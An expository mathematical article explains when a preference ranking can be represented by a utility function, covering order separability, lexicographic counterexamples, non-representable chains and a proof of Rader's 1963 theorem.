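# When preferences can be represented by a utility function: Rader's 1963 theorem and its conditions

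## Preferences, utility functions and the topological terms

Economists and decision theorists describe what a person wants with either a ranking or a utility function. A ranking compares options in pairs, stating whether one is at least as good as the other. A utility function assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Numbers are easier to calculate with, and many applied models start from a utility function without mentioning the underlying ranking. Any utility function gives a ranking, since one can compare the numbers, but some rankings cannot be represented by a utility function, even if they cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. In 1963 the economist Trout Rader published a general condition under which a ranking can be represented this way. Bosi and Sbaiz (2025), in *Upper semicontinuous utilities for all upper semicontinuous total preorders*,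 consider his theorem the most famous result of its kind. It uses terms from the theory of orderings and from topology.

### Preference relations

Let X be the set of options, such as dinners, job offers or baskets of groceries. A preference relation on X is a complete and transitive ranking ≽, where x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". Complete means that for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Transitive means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Mathematicians also call such a relation a total preorder.

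Strict preference and indifference are both defined from ≽. The strict statement x ≻ y ("x is better than y") means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold. Completeness allows indifference, where a person has compared two options and found them tied, but rules out being unable to compare them.

For each option x, the worse set W(x) contains every option strictly worse than x, and the better set B(x) contains every option strictly better than x.

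Suppose Ana ranks four drinks. Coffee is her favourite, she is indifferent between tea and juice, and water comes last. Then W(water), the set of drinks worse than water, is empty, W(tea) and W(juice) both contain only water, and W(coffee) contains tea, juice and water. These sets are nested, as they are for every preference relation. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity anything worse than y is also worse than x, so W(x) contains W(y). The sets also preserve the whole ranking, because x ≻ y holds exactly when y belongs to W(x). De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, similarly treat a preference relation as a chain of nested sets, but they use the slightly larger set of options no better than x. Describing a ranking through sets makes topology useful here, since topology deals with sets.

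### Utility functions

A utility function for ≽ is a function u from X to the real numbers with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. A ranking that has one is representable. Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, define a utility function as one that gives indifferent options equal numbers and a strictly better option a higher number. For a complete ranking the two definitions agree. If u(x) ≥ u(y) but x ≽ y failed, completeness would give y ≻ x, and then u(y) would exceed u(x), which is a contradiction.

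The numbers 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and juice, and 1 for water represent Ana's preferences. So do 100, 2, 2 and −7. Counting the options in each drink's worse set also works, and gives 3, 1, 1 and 0.

This freedom is general. Let f be a strictly increasing function, meaning that f(s) > f(t) whenever s > t. Then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so f(u) is a utility function for the same ranking. The converse is also true. If u and v are both utility functions for ≽, define f by sending each value u(x) to v(x). No value of u gets two different images, because u(x) = u(y) implies x ∼ y and hence v(x) = v(y). And f is strictly increasing, because u(x) > u(y) implies x ≻ y and hence v(x) > v(y). A utility function is therefore unique up to a strictly increasing transformation, and only the order of its numbers carries meaning. The gap of 98 between coffee and tea in Ana's second set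 of numbers does not make coffee a great favourite. (Theories of choice under risk do attach meaning to such gaps, but they start from preferences over lotteries and make further assumptions about them.)

The function that sends t to t/(1 + |t|) is strictly increasing and takes values strictly between −1 and 1. Composing it with any utility function therefore gives a bounded utility function for the same ranking, which is useful in proofs. So a theorem that guarantees a utility function with values between 0 and 1 is no stronger than one that allows all real values.

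### Open sets and countable bases

On the real line, a set is open if every point in it has some interval around it that lies inside the set. The interval (0, 1), which excludes its endpoints, is open, but [0, 1), which includes 0, is not, because any interval around 0 contains negative numbers. A set is closed if its complement is open.

A topology extends this to sets that may have no notion of distance. It is a choice of which subsets of X count as open, subject to three rules: the empty set and X are open, any union of open sets is open, and any intersection of finitely many open sets is open. A set together with a topology is a topological space.

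A space usually has too many open sets to list. A base is a smaller family of open sets whose unions produce all the others. The open intervals form a base for the real line, but there are still too many to list. A set is countable if its members fit on a single list (first, second, third and so on), even if the list never ends. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, recalls the facts needed to find a countable base for the line: the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are countable, the real numbers are not, and between any two real numbers lies a rational one.

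If t is a point in an open set G on the line, some interval (t − ε, t + ε) lies inside G. There is a rational number p between t − ε and t, and another, q, between t and t + ε, so the interval (p, q) contains t and lies inside G. Since this holds for every point of G, G is a union of intervals with rational endpoints. These intervals therefore form a base, which is countable because there are countably many pairs of rational numbers. A space with a countable base is called second countable. The plane is also second countable, by the same argument with rectangles whose corners have rational coordinates.

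A space is separable if it has a countable subset that meets every non-empty open set. The rational numbers are such a subset of the real line. Every second countable space is separable, because taking one point from each non-empty set in the countable base gives such a subset. A separable space whose topology comes from a distance is also second countable, because the balls of radius 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on around the points of the countable subset form a countable base.

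Without a distance, a separable space may not have a countable base. An example is an uncountable set with a fixed point p, where the open sets are the empty set and every set that contains p. Every non-empty open set contains p, so the space is separable. For each other point x, the pair {p, x} is open and is not a union of smaller open sets, so every base must include it. There are uncountably many such pairs, so no base is countable. The example is artificial, but the difference matters for reading the literature because Dean states Rader's theorem for separable metric spaces (spaces with a distance), while Bosi and Sbaiz state it for second countable spaces in general.

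### Upper semicontinuity and continuity

Suppose a consumer ranks bundles (a, b) of a kilos of rice and b litres of milk by the product ab. The bundle x = (4, 4) scores 16 and y = (3, 5) scores 15, so y belongs to W(x), the set of bundles worse than x. Any bundle within distance 0.1 of y has at most 3.1 kilos and 5.1 litres, so it scores at most 15.81. A whole disc of bundles around y is therefore worse than x. There is also such a disc around a bundle that scores 15.99, but it is smaller. W(x) is open in the sense that if a bundle is worse than x, so are all bundles close enough to it.

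A preference relation is upper semicontinuous if W(x) is open for every x. Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, instead requires that, for every x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set. By completeness, that set is the complement of W(x), so the two definitions are equivalent. For bundles of goods, this means that if every bundle in a sequence is at least as good as x, and the sequence approaches a bundle y, then y is also at least as good as x.

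Dean gives an example of what the condition permits. Let the options be exam scores strictly between 0 and 1, with a pass mark of 0.5. Someone who cares only about passing is indifferent among all passing scores and among all failing scores, and strictly prefers any pass to any fail. The worse set of a passing score is the interval (0, 0.5), which is open, and the worse set of a failing score is empty, so the ranking is upper semicontinuous. However, the better set of a failing score is [0.5, 1), which is not open because it contains 0.5 but no scores just below it.

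If a pass instead requires a score strictly above 0.5, the worse set of a pass becomes (0, 0.5]. Upper semicontinuity then fails, because a score of exactly 0.5 is a fail while scores just above it are passes. Dean describes an upper semicontinuous preference as one that may jump down but not up, meaning that a small step away from an option can make things abruptly worse but not abruptly better.

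A preference is lower semicontinuous if every better set B(x) is open. Reversing the ranking swaps the better sets with the worse sets, so it turns upper semicontinuity into lower semicontinuity and vice versa. If u is a utility function for the original ranking, −u is a utility function for the reversed one. Any theorem about upper semicontinuous preferences therefore has a lower semicontinuous version that needs no separate proof, and De Pascale and Pegon state Rader's theorem in that version.

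A preference is continuous if it is both upper and lower semicontinuous. Border shows that on a metric space this is equivalent to requiring that whenever y ≻ x, every option close enough to y is better than every option close enough to x. The equivalence is not immediate, because the definition lets only one option vary at a time.

The harder direction has a short proof. Suppose y ≻ x. If some option z lies strictly between them, then B(z) is an open set around y, W(z) is an open set around x, and everything in B(z) is better than z, which is better than everything in W(z). If nothing lies strictly between them, B(x) serves as the open set around y and W(y) as the open set around x. Every option in B(x) is at least as good as y, since otherwise it would lie strictly between x and y, and for the same reason no option in W(y) is better than x. In both cases, every option in the open set around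 y is better than every option in the open set around x.

Similarly, a real function u on X is upper semicontinuous if, for every number r, the set of points x with u(x) < r is open. In the original exam example, the function that equals 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards is upper semicontinuous, because the only such sets are the empty set, (0, 0.5) and the whole space, which are all open. If an upper semicontinuous function u represents a preference, the preference is also upper semicontinuous, because W(x) is the set of options z with u(z) < u(x).

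A utility function that represents an upper semicontinuous preference need not be upper semicontinuous itself. For example, ranking the real numbers by size gives a continuous preference. Let u(t) = t when t is at most 0 and u(t) = t + 1 when t is above 0. This u is strictly increasing, so it represents the ranking. But u is below 1/2 exactly when t is at most 0, and the set of such t is not open, so u is not upper semicontinuous. The function u(t) = t represents the same ranking and is continuous. Whether a utility function exists is a separate question from whether one can choose it to be upper semicontinuous.

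### Continuity depends on the topology

Whether a preference meets these continuity conditions depends on the topology, so the same ranking can satisfy a condition in one topology and fail it in another. In the discrete topology, every subset of X is open. All worse sets and better sets are therefore open, and every preference is continuous, including rankings of the plane that are discontinuous in its ordinary topology. At the other extreme, only the empty set and X are open. Upper semicontinuity requires every W(x) to be open, and W(x) cannot be X because x is not worse than itself, so every W(x) must be empty. The only upper semicontinuous preference is then indifference among all options.

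The smallest topology in which a given preference is continuous lies between these extremes. Voorneveld and Weibull describe it as the order topology, which is generated by the preference's worse sets and better sets. The preference is also continuous in any topology that contains the order topology.

Schenone (2020), in *Final topology for preference spaces*, concludes from this that all preferences are inherently continuous, and that some merely look discontinuous in a topology the theorist has imposed from outside. He imagines a consumer who gains nothing from more than 10 units of either of two goods. The bundles (10, 10) and (1000, 1000) are far apart in ordinary distance, but the consumer is indifferent between them, and Schenone sees no economic reason to treat them as distant.

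The argument is fair as far as it goes, but, as Schenone acknowledges, continuity then places no restriction on preferences. On an uncountable set, the discrete topology makes every preference continuous, but it has no countable base, because each single point is an open set and every base has to include all of them. A theorem that assumes both a countable base and open worse sets therefore does not apply. Quantities measured in kilos or litres do have a natural topology, and there it is a real restriction on a consumer's preferences to require that any bundle worse than x stays worse after a small enough change.

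When X is finite, a utility function always exists, since u(x) can be the number of members of W(x). This method fails for the real numbers ranked by size, because every worse set is infinite, but u(t) = t works. Some rankings of infinite sets have no utility function at all. For example, lexicographic preferences on the plane, which compare a first attribute and use the second only to break ties, are complete and transitive but have no utility function. Completeness and transitivity are therefore not enough, and De Pascale and Pegon note that the missing assumption is one of countability.

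## The exact condition for a utility function, and preferences that fail it

### Countable sets of options

Counting the options worse than x fails when there are infinitely many of them, but we can add up weights instead if the whole set of options is countable. We list the options as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, give dₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), and define u(x) as the total weight of the options no better than x. The weights add up to at most 1, so u(x) is finite even if infinitely many options are no better than x.

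This u represents the ranking. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity every option no better than y is also no better than x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, the total for x also includes the weight of x itself, which is not in the total for y because x is better than y, so u(x) > u(y).

Ana ranks coffee first, tea and juice tied, and water last. We can list her drinks as tea, water, coffee, juice, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 in that order. Only water is no better than water, so u(water) = 1/4. Tea, juice and water are all no better than tea, so u(tea) = 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 13/16, and u(juice) is the same. All four drinks are no better than coffee, so u(coffee) = 15/16. If we list the drinks as coffee, tea, juice, water instead, the values are 1/16 for water, 7/16 for tea and juice, and 15/16 for coffee. Changing the list can change the values but not how they rank the drinks. Voorneveld and Weibull,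 who use this construction, allow any positive weights with a finite sum.

The weights also work for the rational numbers ranked by size, where every worse set is infinite and no option has an immediate neighbour. The resulting scale is uneven, because for any rational q, u(q) exceeds the utility of every smaller rational by at least the weight of q, however close the two numbers are.

Another method uses only rational values. The first option in the list, d₁, gets the number 0, and the others get their numbers in order. An option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. An option better than all earlier ones gets the highest number so far plus 1, and one worse than all of them gets the lowest so far minus 1. Any other option gets the midpoint between the numbers of its two nearest neighbours among the earlier options. A suitable number is always available, because only finitely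 many are in use at each step and there are rationals between any two of them. The idea goes back to Georg Cantor's work on ordered sets in the 1890s. *On finite width questionable representations of orders* (2019) derives a binary representation of all countable total orders from a theorem that Cantor published in 1895.

Every preference relation on a countable set therefore has a utility function. Neither method extends directly to uncountable sets, because their options cannot all be put on a list. Giving every option a positive weight without using a list does not help, because uncountably many positive weights always have an infinite total. Suppose the total were a finite number T. Then, for each positive whole number n, fewer than nT options could weigh more than 1/n. Every positive weight exceeds 1/n for some n, so all the options could be put on a list, which is impossible for an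 uncountable set.

### Order separability

An uncountable set of options can still have a utility function if the preference relation on it is order separable, meaning that there is a countable set D of options such that whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ≽ d ≻ y. In words, d is better than y and no better than x. Since d can be x itself, every ranking of a countable set is order separable, with the whole set as D. The real numbers ranked by size are order separable with the rationals as D, because there is a rational between any two distinct real numbers.

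A preference relation has a utility function exactly when it is order separable. The theorem makes no other assumptions about X, so X needs no topology.

To get from order separability to a utility function, list D as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and define

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with x ≽ dₙ.

The function u assigns a number to every option in X, although only members of D have weights. If x ≽ y, then x ≽ dₙ whenever y ≽ dₙ, so the sum for x includes every term in the sum for y, and u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, then by order separability there is some dₙ with x ≽ dₙ ≻ y. The sum for x includes 2⁻ⁿ and the sum for y does not, so u(x) ≥ u(y) + 2⁻ⁿ > u(y). The function u is also upper semicontinuous whenever the preference is.

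For the other direction, suppose u is a utility function for the ranking, and let S be the set of its values. We build D from two countable collections of options.

The first collection makes the utilities of D dense in S. For each pair of rational numbers p < q, it contains one option whose utility is strictly between p and q, if such an option exists. The collection is countable because there are countably many pairs of rationals. Any open interval that contains a value in S also contains rationals p and q on either side of that value, so it contains the utility of the option chosen for p and q.

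The second collection deals with jumps in S. A jump is a pair of values s < t in S with no other value of S between them. The intervals (s, t) for different jumps do not overlap, and each contains a rational number, so there are only countably many jumps. For each jump, the collection includes one option whose utility is the upper value t.

Let D contain all the options chosen in both ways, and suppose x ≻ y, so u(x) > u(y). If some value in S lies strictly between u(y) and u(x), then D has an option d whose utility also lies strictly between them, so x ≻ d ≻ y. If no value in S lies between them, u(y) and u(x) form a jump, and D has an option d with u(d) = u(x), so x ∼ d ≻ y. In both cases x ≽ d ≻ y, which completes the proof.

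The jumps need separate treatment because a dense selection of options can miss their ends. Suppose the utilities fill the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], and we select options whose utilities are the rational numbers in these intervals other than 2. This selection is dense in the required sense. But if u(x) = 2 and u(y) = 1, the only utility above u(y) and no higher than u(x) is 2, and no selected option has that utility.

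If a ranking of X has a utility function, the same function represents the ranking on any subset of X, so a ranking that has no utility function on some subset has none on X. By the theorem, every subset of X is also order separable if X is. This is not obvious from the definition, because the members of D may all lie outside the subset.

### Other versions of the condition

Several versions of the criterion are in use. Garrett Birkhoff included one in his book *Lattice Theory*, Gérard Debreu brought another into economics in 1954, and Jean-Yves Jaffray published a third in 1975. The versions differ in what they require of the countable set D.

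| Version | Requirement whenever x ≻ y |
|---|---|
| Order separability, as defined above | x ≽ d ≻ y for some d in D |
| Debreu | x ≽ d ≽ y for some d in D |
| Jaffray | x ≽ d ≻ d′ ≽ y for some d and d′ in D |
| Birkhoff | x ≻ d ≻ y for some d in D, unless x or y is indifferent to a member of D |

The names vary from paper to paper. In *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities*, Bosi, Estevan and Raventós (2024) call Debreu's version perfect separability. In *Semicontinuous planar total preorders on non-separable metric spaces*, Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009) call it order separability. Voorneveld and Weibull use Jaffray's version and reserve "perfectly separable" for the condition in the last row, which they take from a 1980 paper by Dieter Sondermann.

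All four versions are equivalent, although a set D that satisfies one may need more elements to satisfy another. Suppose there are only two options, a ≻ b, and D contains only b. Debreu's condition holds, since a ≽ b ≽ b. But the weighted sum over D gives both options 1/2, so it does not represent the ranking. Order separability would require D to also contain a.

Each of the other three conditions implies Debreu's with the same D. Birkhoff's does because an option in D that is indifferent to x or y can serve as the d between them. Debreu's condition gives a utility function if the formula counts some weights twice. Let v(x) include 2⁻ⁿ once for every n with x ≽ dₙ and once more for every n with x ≻ dₙ. Suppose x ≻ y and x ≽ dₙ ≽ y. If x ≻ dₙ, then v(x) includes the extra 2⁻ⁿ and v(y) does not. Otherwise x ∼ dₙ ≻ y, so v(x) includes 2⁻ⁿ once and v(y) does not include it at all. In both cases,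 v(x) > v(y).

It remains to show that a ranking with a utility function satisfies all the conditions in the table. The proof above already gives order separability. For the other conditions, we add to D an option at the lower end of each jump. If x ≻ y, there is a d in D with x ≽ d ≻ y, as before. The same argument with lower ends in place of upper ends, applied to d and y, gives a d′ in D with d ≻ d′ ≽ y, which is Jaffray's condition. For Birkhoff's condition, if neither x nor y is indifferent to a member of D, their utilities are not the two ends of a jump. Some option's utility therefore lies strictly between theirs, and D contains such an option.

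Cantor originally studied only orders in which another element lies between any two, where one can require x ≻ d ≻ y without exceptions. A ranking with jumps cannot satisfy this stricter condition. Ana's ranking of four drinks fails it, for instance, because no drink lies strictly between coffee and tea.

Giarlotta (2005), in *The representability number of a chain*, states the criterion in topological terms. A chain is a preference relation in which no two different options tie. It has a utility function exactly when it is separable in its order topology and has at most countably many jumps. A jump here is a pair of options with nothing strictly between them. This version helps identify why a ranking has no utility function, because either condition can fail.

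### Lexicographic preferences

Suppose a tenant describes each flat by a pair (a, b), where a measures how quiet the flat is on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if the flat has a balcony and 0 if it does not. The tenant always prefers the quieter flat, and considers the balcony only if two flats are exactly equally quiet. This lexicographic preference on [0, 1] × {0, 1} is complete and transitive, and no two different pairs tie.

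Suppose this preference had a utility function u. At each level of quiet a, a flat with a balcony is better than one without, so u(a, 0) < u(a, 1). The numbers between these two values form a non-empty open interval, which we call the interval for a. At any quieter level a′ > a, a flat without a balcony is still better than a flat at level a with one, so u(a′, 0) > u(a, 1). The interval for a′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, so the two do not overlap.

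Every level of quiet thus has its own interval of numbers, and no two of these intervals overlap. Each interval contains rational numbers, so we can fix a list of the rationals and match each a with the first one on the list that lies in its interval. Different values of a get different rationals, which would make the numbers from 0 to 1 countable. They are uncountable, so u cannot exist.

The proof assumes only that u is a utility function, which need not be continuous or have a formula. It also works however narrow the intervals are, because each still contains a rational. De Pascale and Pegon give the same argument for sets of real numbers. For each real t, they take the set of numbers below t and the set that also includes t. The second set strictly contains the first, so a real-valued index that gives every set a higher number than its proper subsets would again need a separate interval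 for every t.

Order separability leads to the same conclusion. For each a, the set D would have to contain an option better than (a, 0) and no better than (a, 1). The only such option is (a, 1), so D would contain every flat with a balcony and would not be countable.

The argument extends to the unit square, where the second attribute can also take any value from 0 to 1. The square includes the pairs whose second coordinate is 0 or 1, and the lexicographic order ranks them as the tenant does. A utility function on the square would therefore represent the tenant's ranking, which is impossible. For the same reason, lexicographic rankings of the whole plane have no utility function, and neither do those that use further attributes to break remaining ties. But a lexicographic ranking of a finite set of flats has a utility function.

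The two examples fail Giarlotta's criterion for different reasons. In [0, 1] × {0, 1}, nothing lies between (a, 0) and (a, 1), so every a gives a jump, and there are uncountably many. The ranking is still separable in its order topology, since the flats with rational a form a countable subset that meets every non-empty open set. The unit square has no jumps, because (a, 1/2) lies between (a, 0) and (a, 1), but it is not separable. For each a, the options strictly between (a, 0) and (a, 1) form an open set, and these uncountably many sets do not overlap, so no countable subset can have a member in every one.

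Neither failure comes from having too many levels of preference. Each level needs its own real number, so, as De Pascale and Pegon note, a utility function can exist only if there are no more levels than real numbers. The tenant's ranking meets this condition, because the function f(a, b) = a + 2b gives every flat its own number, from 0 to 1 for flats without a balcony and from 2 to 3 for flats with one. But f puts the flats in the wrong order, placing every flat with a balcony above every flat without one.

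f is a utility function for a different tenant, who looks for a balcony first and uses quiet to break ties. That preference is also lexicographic, but it can be represented because the attribute with priority takes only two values, so the utility scale needs only two intervals, one for each value.

Giarlotta gives the general rule. With finitely many attributes, each taking at least two values, a lexicographic ranking has a utility function exactly when all the attributes except the last take only countably many values and the ranking on the last has a utility function. For example, a buyer might compare prices in whole cents and use floor area to break ties. If c is the price in cents and s the area, −c + s/(1 + s) is a utility function, because the second term is less than 1 and cannot outweigh a one-cent difference. If prices could take any real value, no utility function would exist.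 The failure therefore depends on idealising the first attribute as perfectly divisible, and it does not arise when prices or test scores are recorded on a fixed grid.

The rule also covers one infinite case, in which there is a first attribute, a second, a third and so on without end. A utility function then exists exactly when every attribute takes only countably many values. For example, infinite sequences of rational numbers, compared at the first place where they differ, have a utility function. The points in the unit square do not, although there are just as many of these sequences as there are points in the square or real numbers.

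A utility function may not exist even when there is only one good, as Varma (1989) points out in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*. The paper criticises finance textbooks for their treatment of the subject, including one by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller that derives a utility function from completeness and transitivity alone. For example, suppose the options are quantities from 0 up to but not including 2, ranked by their fractional part, with the whole part breaking ties. Then 1.3 is better than 0.3, and 0.31 is better than both. The earlier proof applies unchanged, with the fractional part in place of the level of quiet and the whole part, 0 or 1, in place of the balcony. Nobody is likely to rank quantities of a good this way, but completeness and transitivity don't rule it out.

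### Rankings that are too long

A ranking can also fail to have a utility function because it is too long. The standard example uses the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are followed by ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then, after all of these, ω + ω, and the process continues. Every ordinal has an immediate successor. An ordinal is countable if only countably many ordinals come before it, and there are uncountably many countable ordinals. In the example, the options are the countable ordinals, and later ones are better.

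If u were a utility function for this ranking, u(α) < u(α + 1) would hold for every countable ordinal α. The intervals between these pairs of values would be uncountably many and would not overlap, and each would contain a rational number. As with the lexicographic tenant, this is impossible because there are only countably many rational numbers.

Unlike in the tenant's case, each worse set here has a utility function, because only countably many options are worse than a given α and the weighted sum represents the ranking on them. However, no single function represents the ranking on all the options. There are enough real numbers to give each countable ordinal a different one, but no such assignment preserves the order.

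The preference for larger countable ordinals is not order separable. Suppose D is any countable set of countable ordinals. Only countably many ordinals come before each member of D, so only countably many come before at least one member. Hence some countable ordinal β is at or beyond every member of D. Then β + 2 is better than β + 1, but no member of D is better than β + 1, so D does not separate the two.

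If a ranking has a utility function, some countable sequence of options eventually reaches or passes every option. A best option does this alone if there is one, and otherwise one can pick options whose utilities approach the upper limit of the scale. The countable ordinals have no such sequence, so they have no utility function. The unit square fails for a different reason, since it has a best option, (1, 1), and a worst, (0, 0). Campión and colleagues prove that every non-representable part of the lexicographic plane has a countable set of options such that every option in that part lies between two members of the set.

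The reversed ranking, in which earlier ordinals are better, has no utility function either. If it had one, the negative of that function would represent the original ranking.

### The classification of non-representable rankings

*The non-existence of a utility function* (2002), by Alan Beardon, Juan Carlos Candeal, Gerhard Herden and colleagues, classifies all preference relations that lack a utility function. Its theorem is about chains, which are rankings without ties, but it also covers rankings with ties. Merging all options that are ranked equally turns any preference relation into a chain, and Campión and colleagues note that this chain has a utility function exactly when the original ranking does.

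By the main theorem of the 2002 paper, a chain has no utility function if and only if it belongs to at least one of four classes (long, planar, Aronszajn-like and Souslin). Long chains contain a copy of the countable ordinals, in their usual or reversed order. Planar chains contain a copy of a subset of the lexicographic plane that has no utility function, such as [0, 1] × {0, 1}. The other two classes are named after the mathematicians Nachman Aronszajn and Mikhail Souslin.

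An Aronszajn chain is an uncountable chain that is not long and in which every part that has a utility function is countable. The whole chain therefore has no utility function. The lexicographic square, by contrast, has uncountable parts that do have one, such as the pairs (a, 0), which are ranked like the numbers from 0 to 1. Set theorists can construct Aronszajn chains from the usual axioms, but the construction takes uncountably many stages and does not correspond to any familiar way of choosing.

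In a Souslin chain, every collection of non-overlapping, non-empty open intervals is countable, but no countable subset is dense. The argument used for the tenant and the ordinals needs uncountably many separate intervals, so it does not apply to a Souslin chain without jumps. The only reason such a chain has no utility function is that it is not separable. Giarlotta notes that the usual axioms of set theory do not determine whether Souslin chains exist.

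Later papers give three classes instead of four. In Giarlotta's statement of the theorem, a chain has no utility function if and only if it is long, contains a non-representable part of the lexicographic plane, or contains an Aronszajn chain. Campión and colleagues also list the long, planar and Aronszajn classes. This is consistent with the 2002 version, because Giarlotta's statement implies that any Souslin chain belongs to at least one of the three. The definitions vary slightly. Campión and colleagues define long chains using the countable ordinals only in their usual order, which moves the reversed ordinals into the Aronszajn class.

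The easy direction of the theorem is that a ranking containing any of these chains has no utility function, because the chains themselves have none. The harder direction is that every ranking without a utility function contains at least one of them. Planar chains are the most relevant class for modeling choices, since they need only a continuous attribute with absolute priority and something to break ties. The other classes require uncountable constructions that don't arise from ordinary descriptions of goods or outcomes.

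### Scales that can replace the real numbers

If a ranking has no utility function, one can still describe it with values from a scale larger than the real numbers. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, shows that a transitive ordering of any set of alternatives has a utility whose values are vectors of real numbers, compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. In the tenant's ranking, for example, the utility of the flat (a, b) is the vector (a, b).

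The general result has a short proof. By the axiom of choice, all the options can be arranged in a sequence, possibly uncountably long, in which every non-empty collection of places has a first member. Each option x gets a vector with one entry for every option z, in the order of the sequence. The entry is 0 if x is worse than z, 1 if they tie, and 2 if x is better. If x ≻ y, every entry for x is at least as large as the corresponding entry for y. The vectors differ at x's own place, where the entry is 1 for x and 0 for y. At the first place where they differ, x has the larger entry.

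Giarlotta uses these 0–1–2 vectors but compares x only with the members of a set D that satisfies Debreu's condition. This is enough because, whenever x ≻ y, some member of D gives x and y different entries. If D is countable, the vector is a sequence of digits, such as 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which can be read as the decimal 0.2012... The digits never exceed 2, so a larger digit at the first difference always means a larger number. The decimal is therefore a real-valued utility function. The vectors can be reduced to single numbers in this way exactly when the preference is order separable.

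Giarlotta measures how far a ranking is from having an ordinary utility function by the smallest number of real components it needs. Rankings that have a utility function need at most one. The tenant's ranking needs two, and lexicographic rankings of n real attributes need n. The number of components can be smaller than the number of attributes. For example, a ranking that uses a real attribute, then a yes-or-no attribute, then another real attribute, then another yes-or-no attribute needs only three components, because a yes-or-no attribute followed by a real one fits on a single scale, as it did for the tenant who looked for a balcony first.

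Varma stresses that some rankings need a vector with uncountably many components. The countable ordinals are an example, as are all other long chains. Giarlotta proves that Aronszajn and Souslin chains also need uncountably many.

Instead of adding components, one can enlarge the number system. Some number systems larger than the reals keep the usual rules of arithmetic and contain infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, a + εb is a utility function for the lexicographic plane. Any difference in a outweighs every real multiple of ε, so b matters only when the values of a are equal. The paper *nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable ordering* proves that a wider class of rankings without a real-valued utility has utilities of this kind, and that most of its results do not depend on the axiom of choice.

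These scales preserve the ranking but lack a convenient property of the real numbers, that enough repetitions of a small gain add up to any larger gain. On these scales, no finite number of gains of size ε adds up to a gain of 1, so there is no rate at which the tenant would trade quiet for balconies.

The values εb, for all real b, lie below 1 but have no least upper bound. If s is an upper bound, then s ≥ ε(b + 1) for every b, so s − ε ≥ εb for every b. This makes s − ε a smaller upper bound. Proofs that find a best option by approaching a limit can therefore fail. Small measurement errors also matter more. Someone who knows a only to the nearest thousandth can still estimate a + b to about that accuracy. But when they compare pairs (a, b), two values of a that look equal may differ slightly, in which case b should play no part in the comparison.

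Chipman identifies a topological condition, which he calls the Axiom of Substitution, under which one component of the vector utility is enough. He also considers people who can compare the intensity of their preferences, for whom the vector utility is unique up to transformations that preserve its group operations, such as multiplication by a constant. Every preference relation has a vector-valued utility, so without such conditions we learn nothing about a preference relation from knowing that one exists. A real-valued utility function exists only if countably many options are enough to separate all the others.

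## What Rader's theorem says and why a utility function exists

Rader's theorem is that every upper semicontinuous preference relation on a second countable space has an upper semicontinuous utility function. In other words, if X has a countable base and ≽ is a complete and transitive ranking whose worse sets W(x) are all open, then ≽ has a utility function such that, for every number r, the options with utility below r form an open set. *A generalization of Rader's utility representation theorem* (Bosi and Zuanon, 2010) states the theorem in this form.

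Under Rader's conditions, therefore, a utility function exists, and one can choose it to be upper semicontinuous. The proof of existence is short and makes it easy to see what goes wrong when a hypothesis is missing.

### Rader and his 1963 paper

Trout Rader was a young economist when he published the theorem. According to HET Website's *John Trout Rader, 1938-1991*, he studied at Yale under Tjalling Koopmans and was a professor at Washington University in St. Louis from 1965. He worked on general equilibrium theory, the study of whether prices can balance supply and demand in all markets at once. *The Existence of a Utility Function to Represent Preferences*, a four-page paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, is the earliest entry in the website's list of his major works. Rader returned to its assumptions in a 1978 paper on preferences that may be intransitive and incomplete.

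Rader's 1963 theorem extends an earlier one by Debreu, which gives a continuous utility function for every continuous preference on a second countable space. Debreu's theorem requires both the better sets and the worse sets to be open, but Rader's needs only the worse sets to be. Bosi and Sbaiz credit Rader with the first proof of the upper semicontinuous version. Dean gives the example of an exam candidate who cares only about scoring at least 0.5. This ranking is upper semicontinuous but not continuous, so only Rader's theorem applies.

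Voorneveld and Weibull also credit Rader with showing that an upper semicontinuous preference on a space with a countable base is order separable. On the last page of his paper, Rader considers when transitivity follows from a weaker assumption.

### The proof that a utility function exists

We cannot give a weight to every option in an uncountable set, but if the space has a countable base, we can put the weights on open sets instead. List the base as B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and define

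v(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k with Bₖ inside W(x).

The total is at most 1, so v(x) is always finite. It measures the size of W(x) by the base sets that are subsets of W(x).

Suppose x ≽ y. Then W(x) contains W(y), so every base set inside W(y) is also inside W(x), and v(x) ≥ v(y).

Now suppose x ≻ y. Then y belongs to W(x), which is open and therefore a union of base sets. One of these, Bₖ, contains y and lies inside W(x). It does not lie inside W(y), because it contains y, and y is not worse than itself. The sum for x therefore includes 2⁻ᵏ and the sum for y does not. Every term in the sum for y also appears in the sum for x, so v(x) ≥ v(y) + 2⁻ᵏ.

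Since the ranking is complete, these two facts make v a utility function.

For Ana's four drinks, we can treat every set of drinks as open and use the single-drink sets as the base. We give {water}, {tea}, {juice} and {coffee} the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Nothing is worse than water, so v(water) = 0. Only water is worse than tea or juice, so both get 1/2. All three are worse than coffee, so coffee gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

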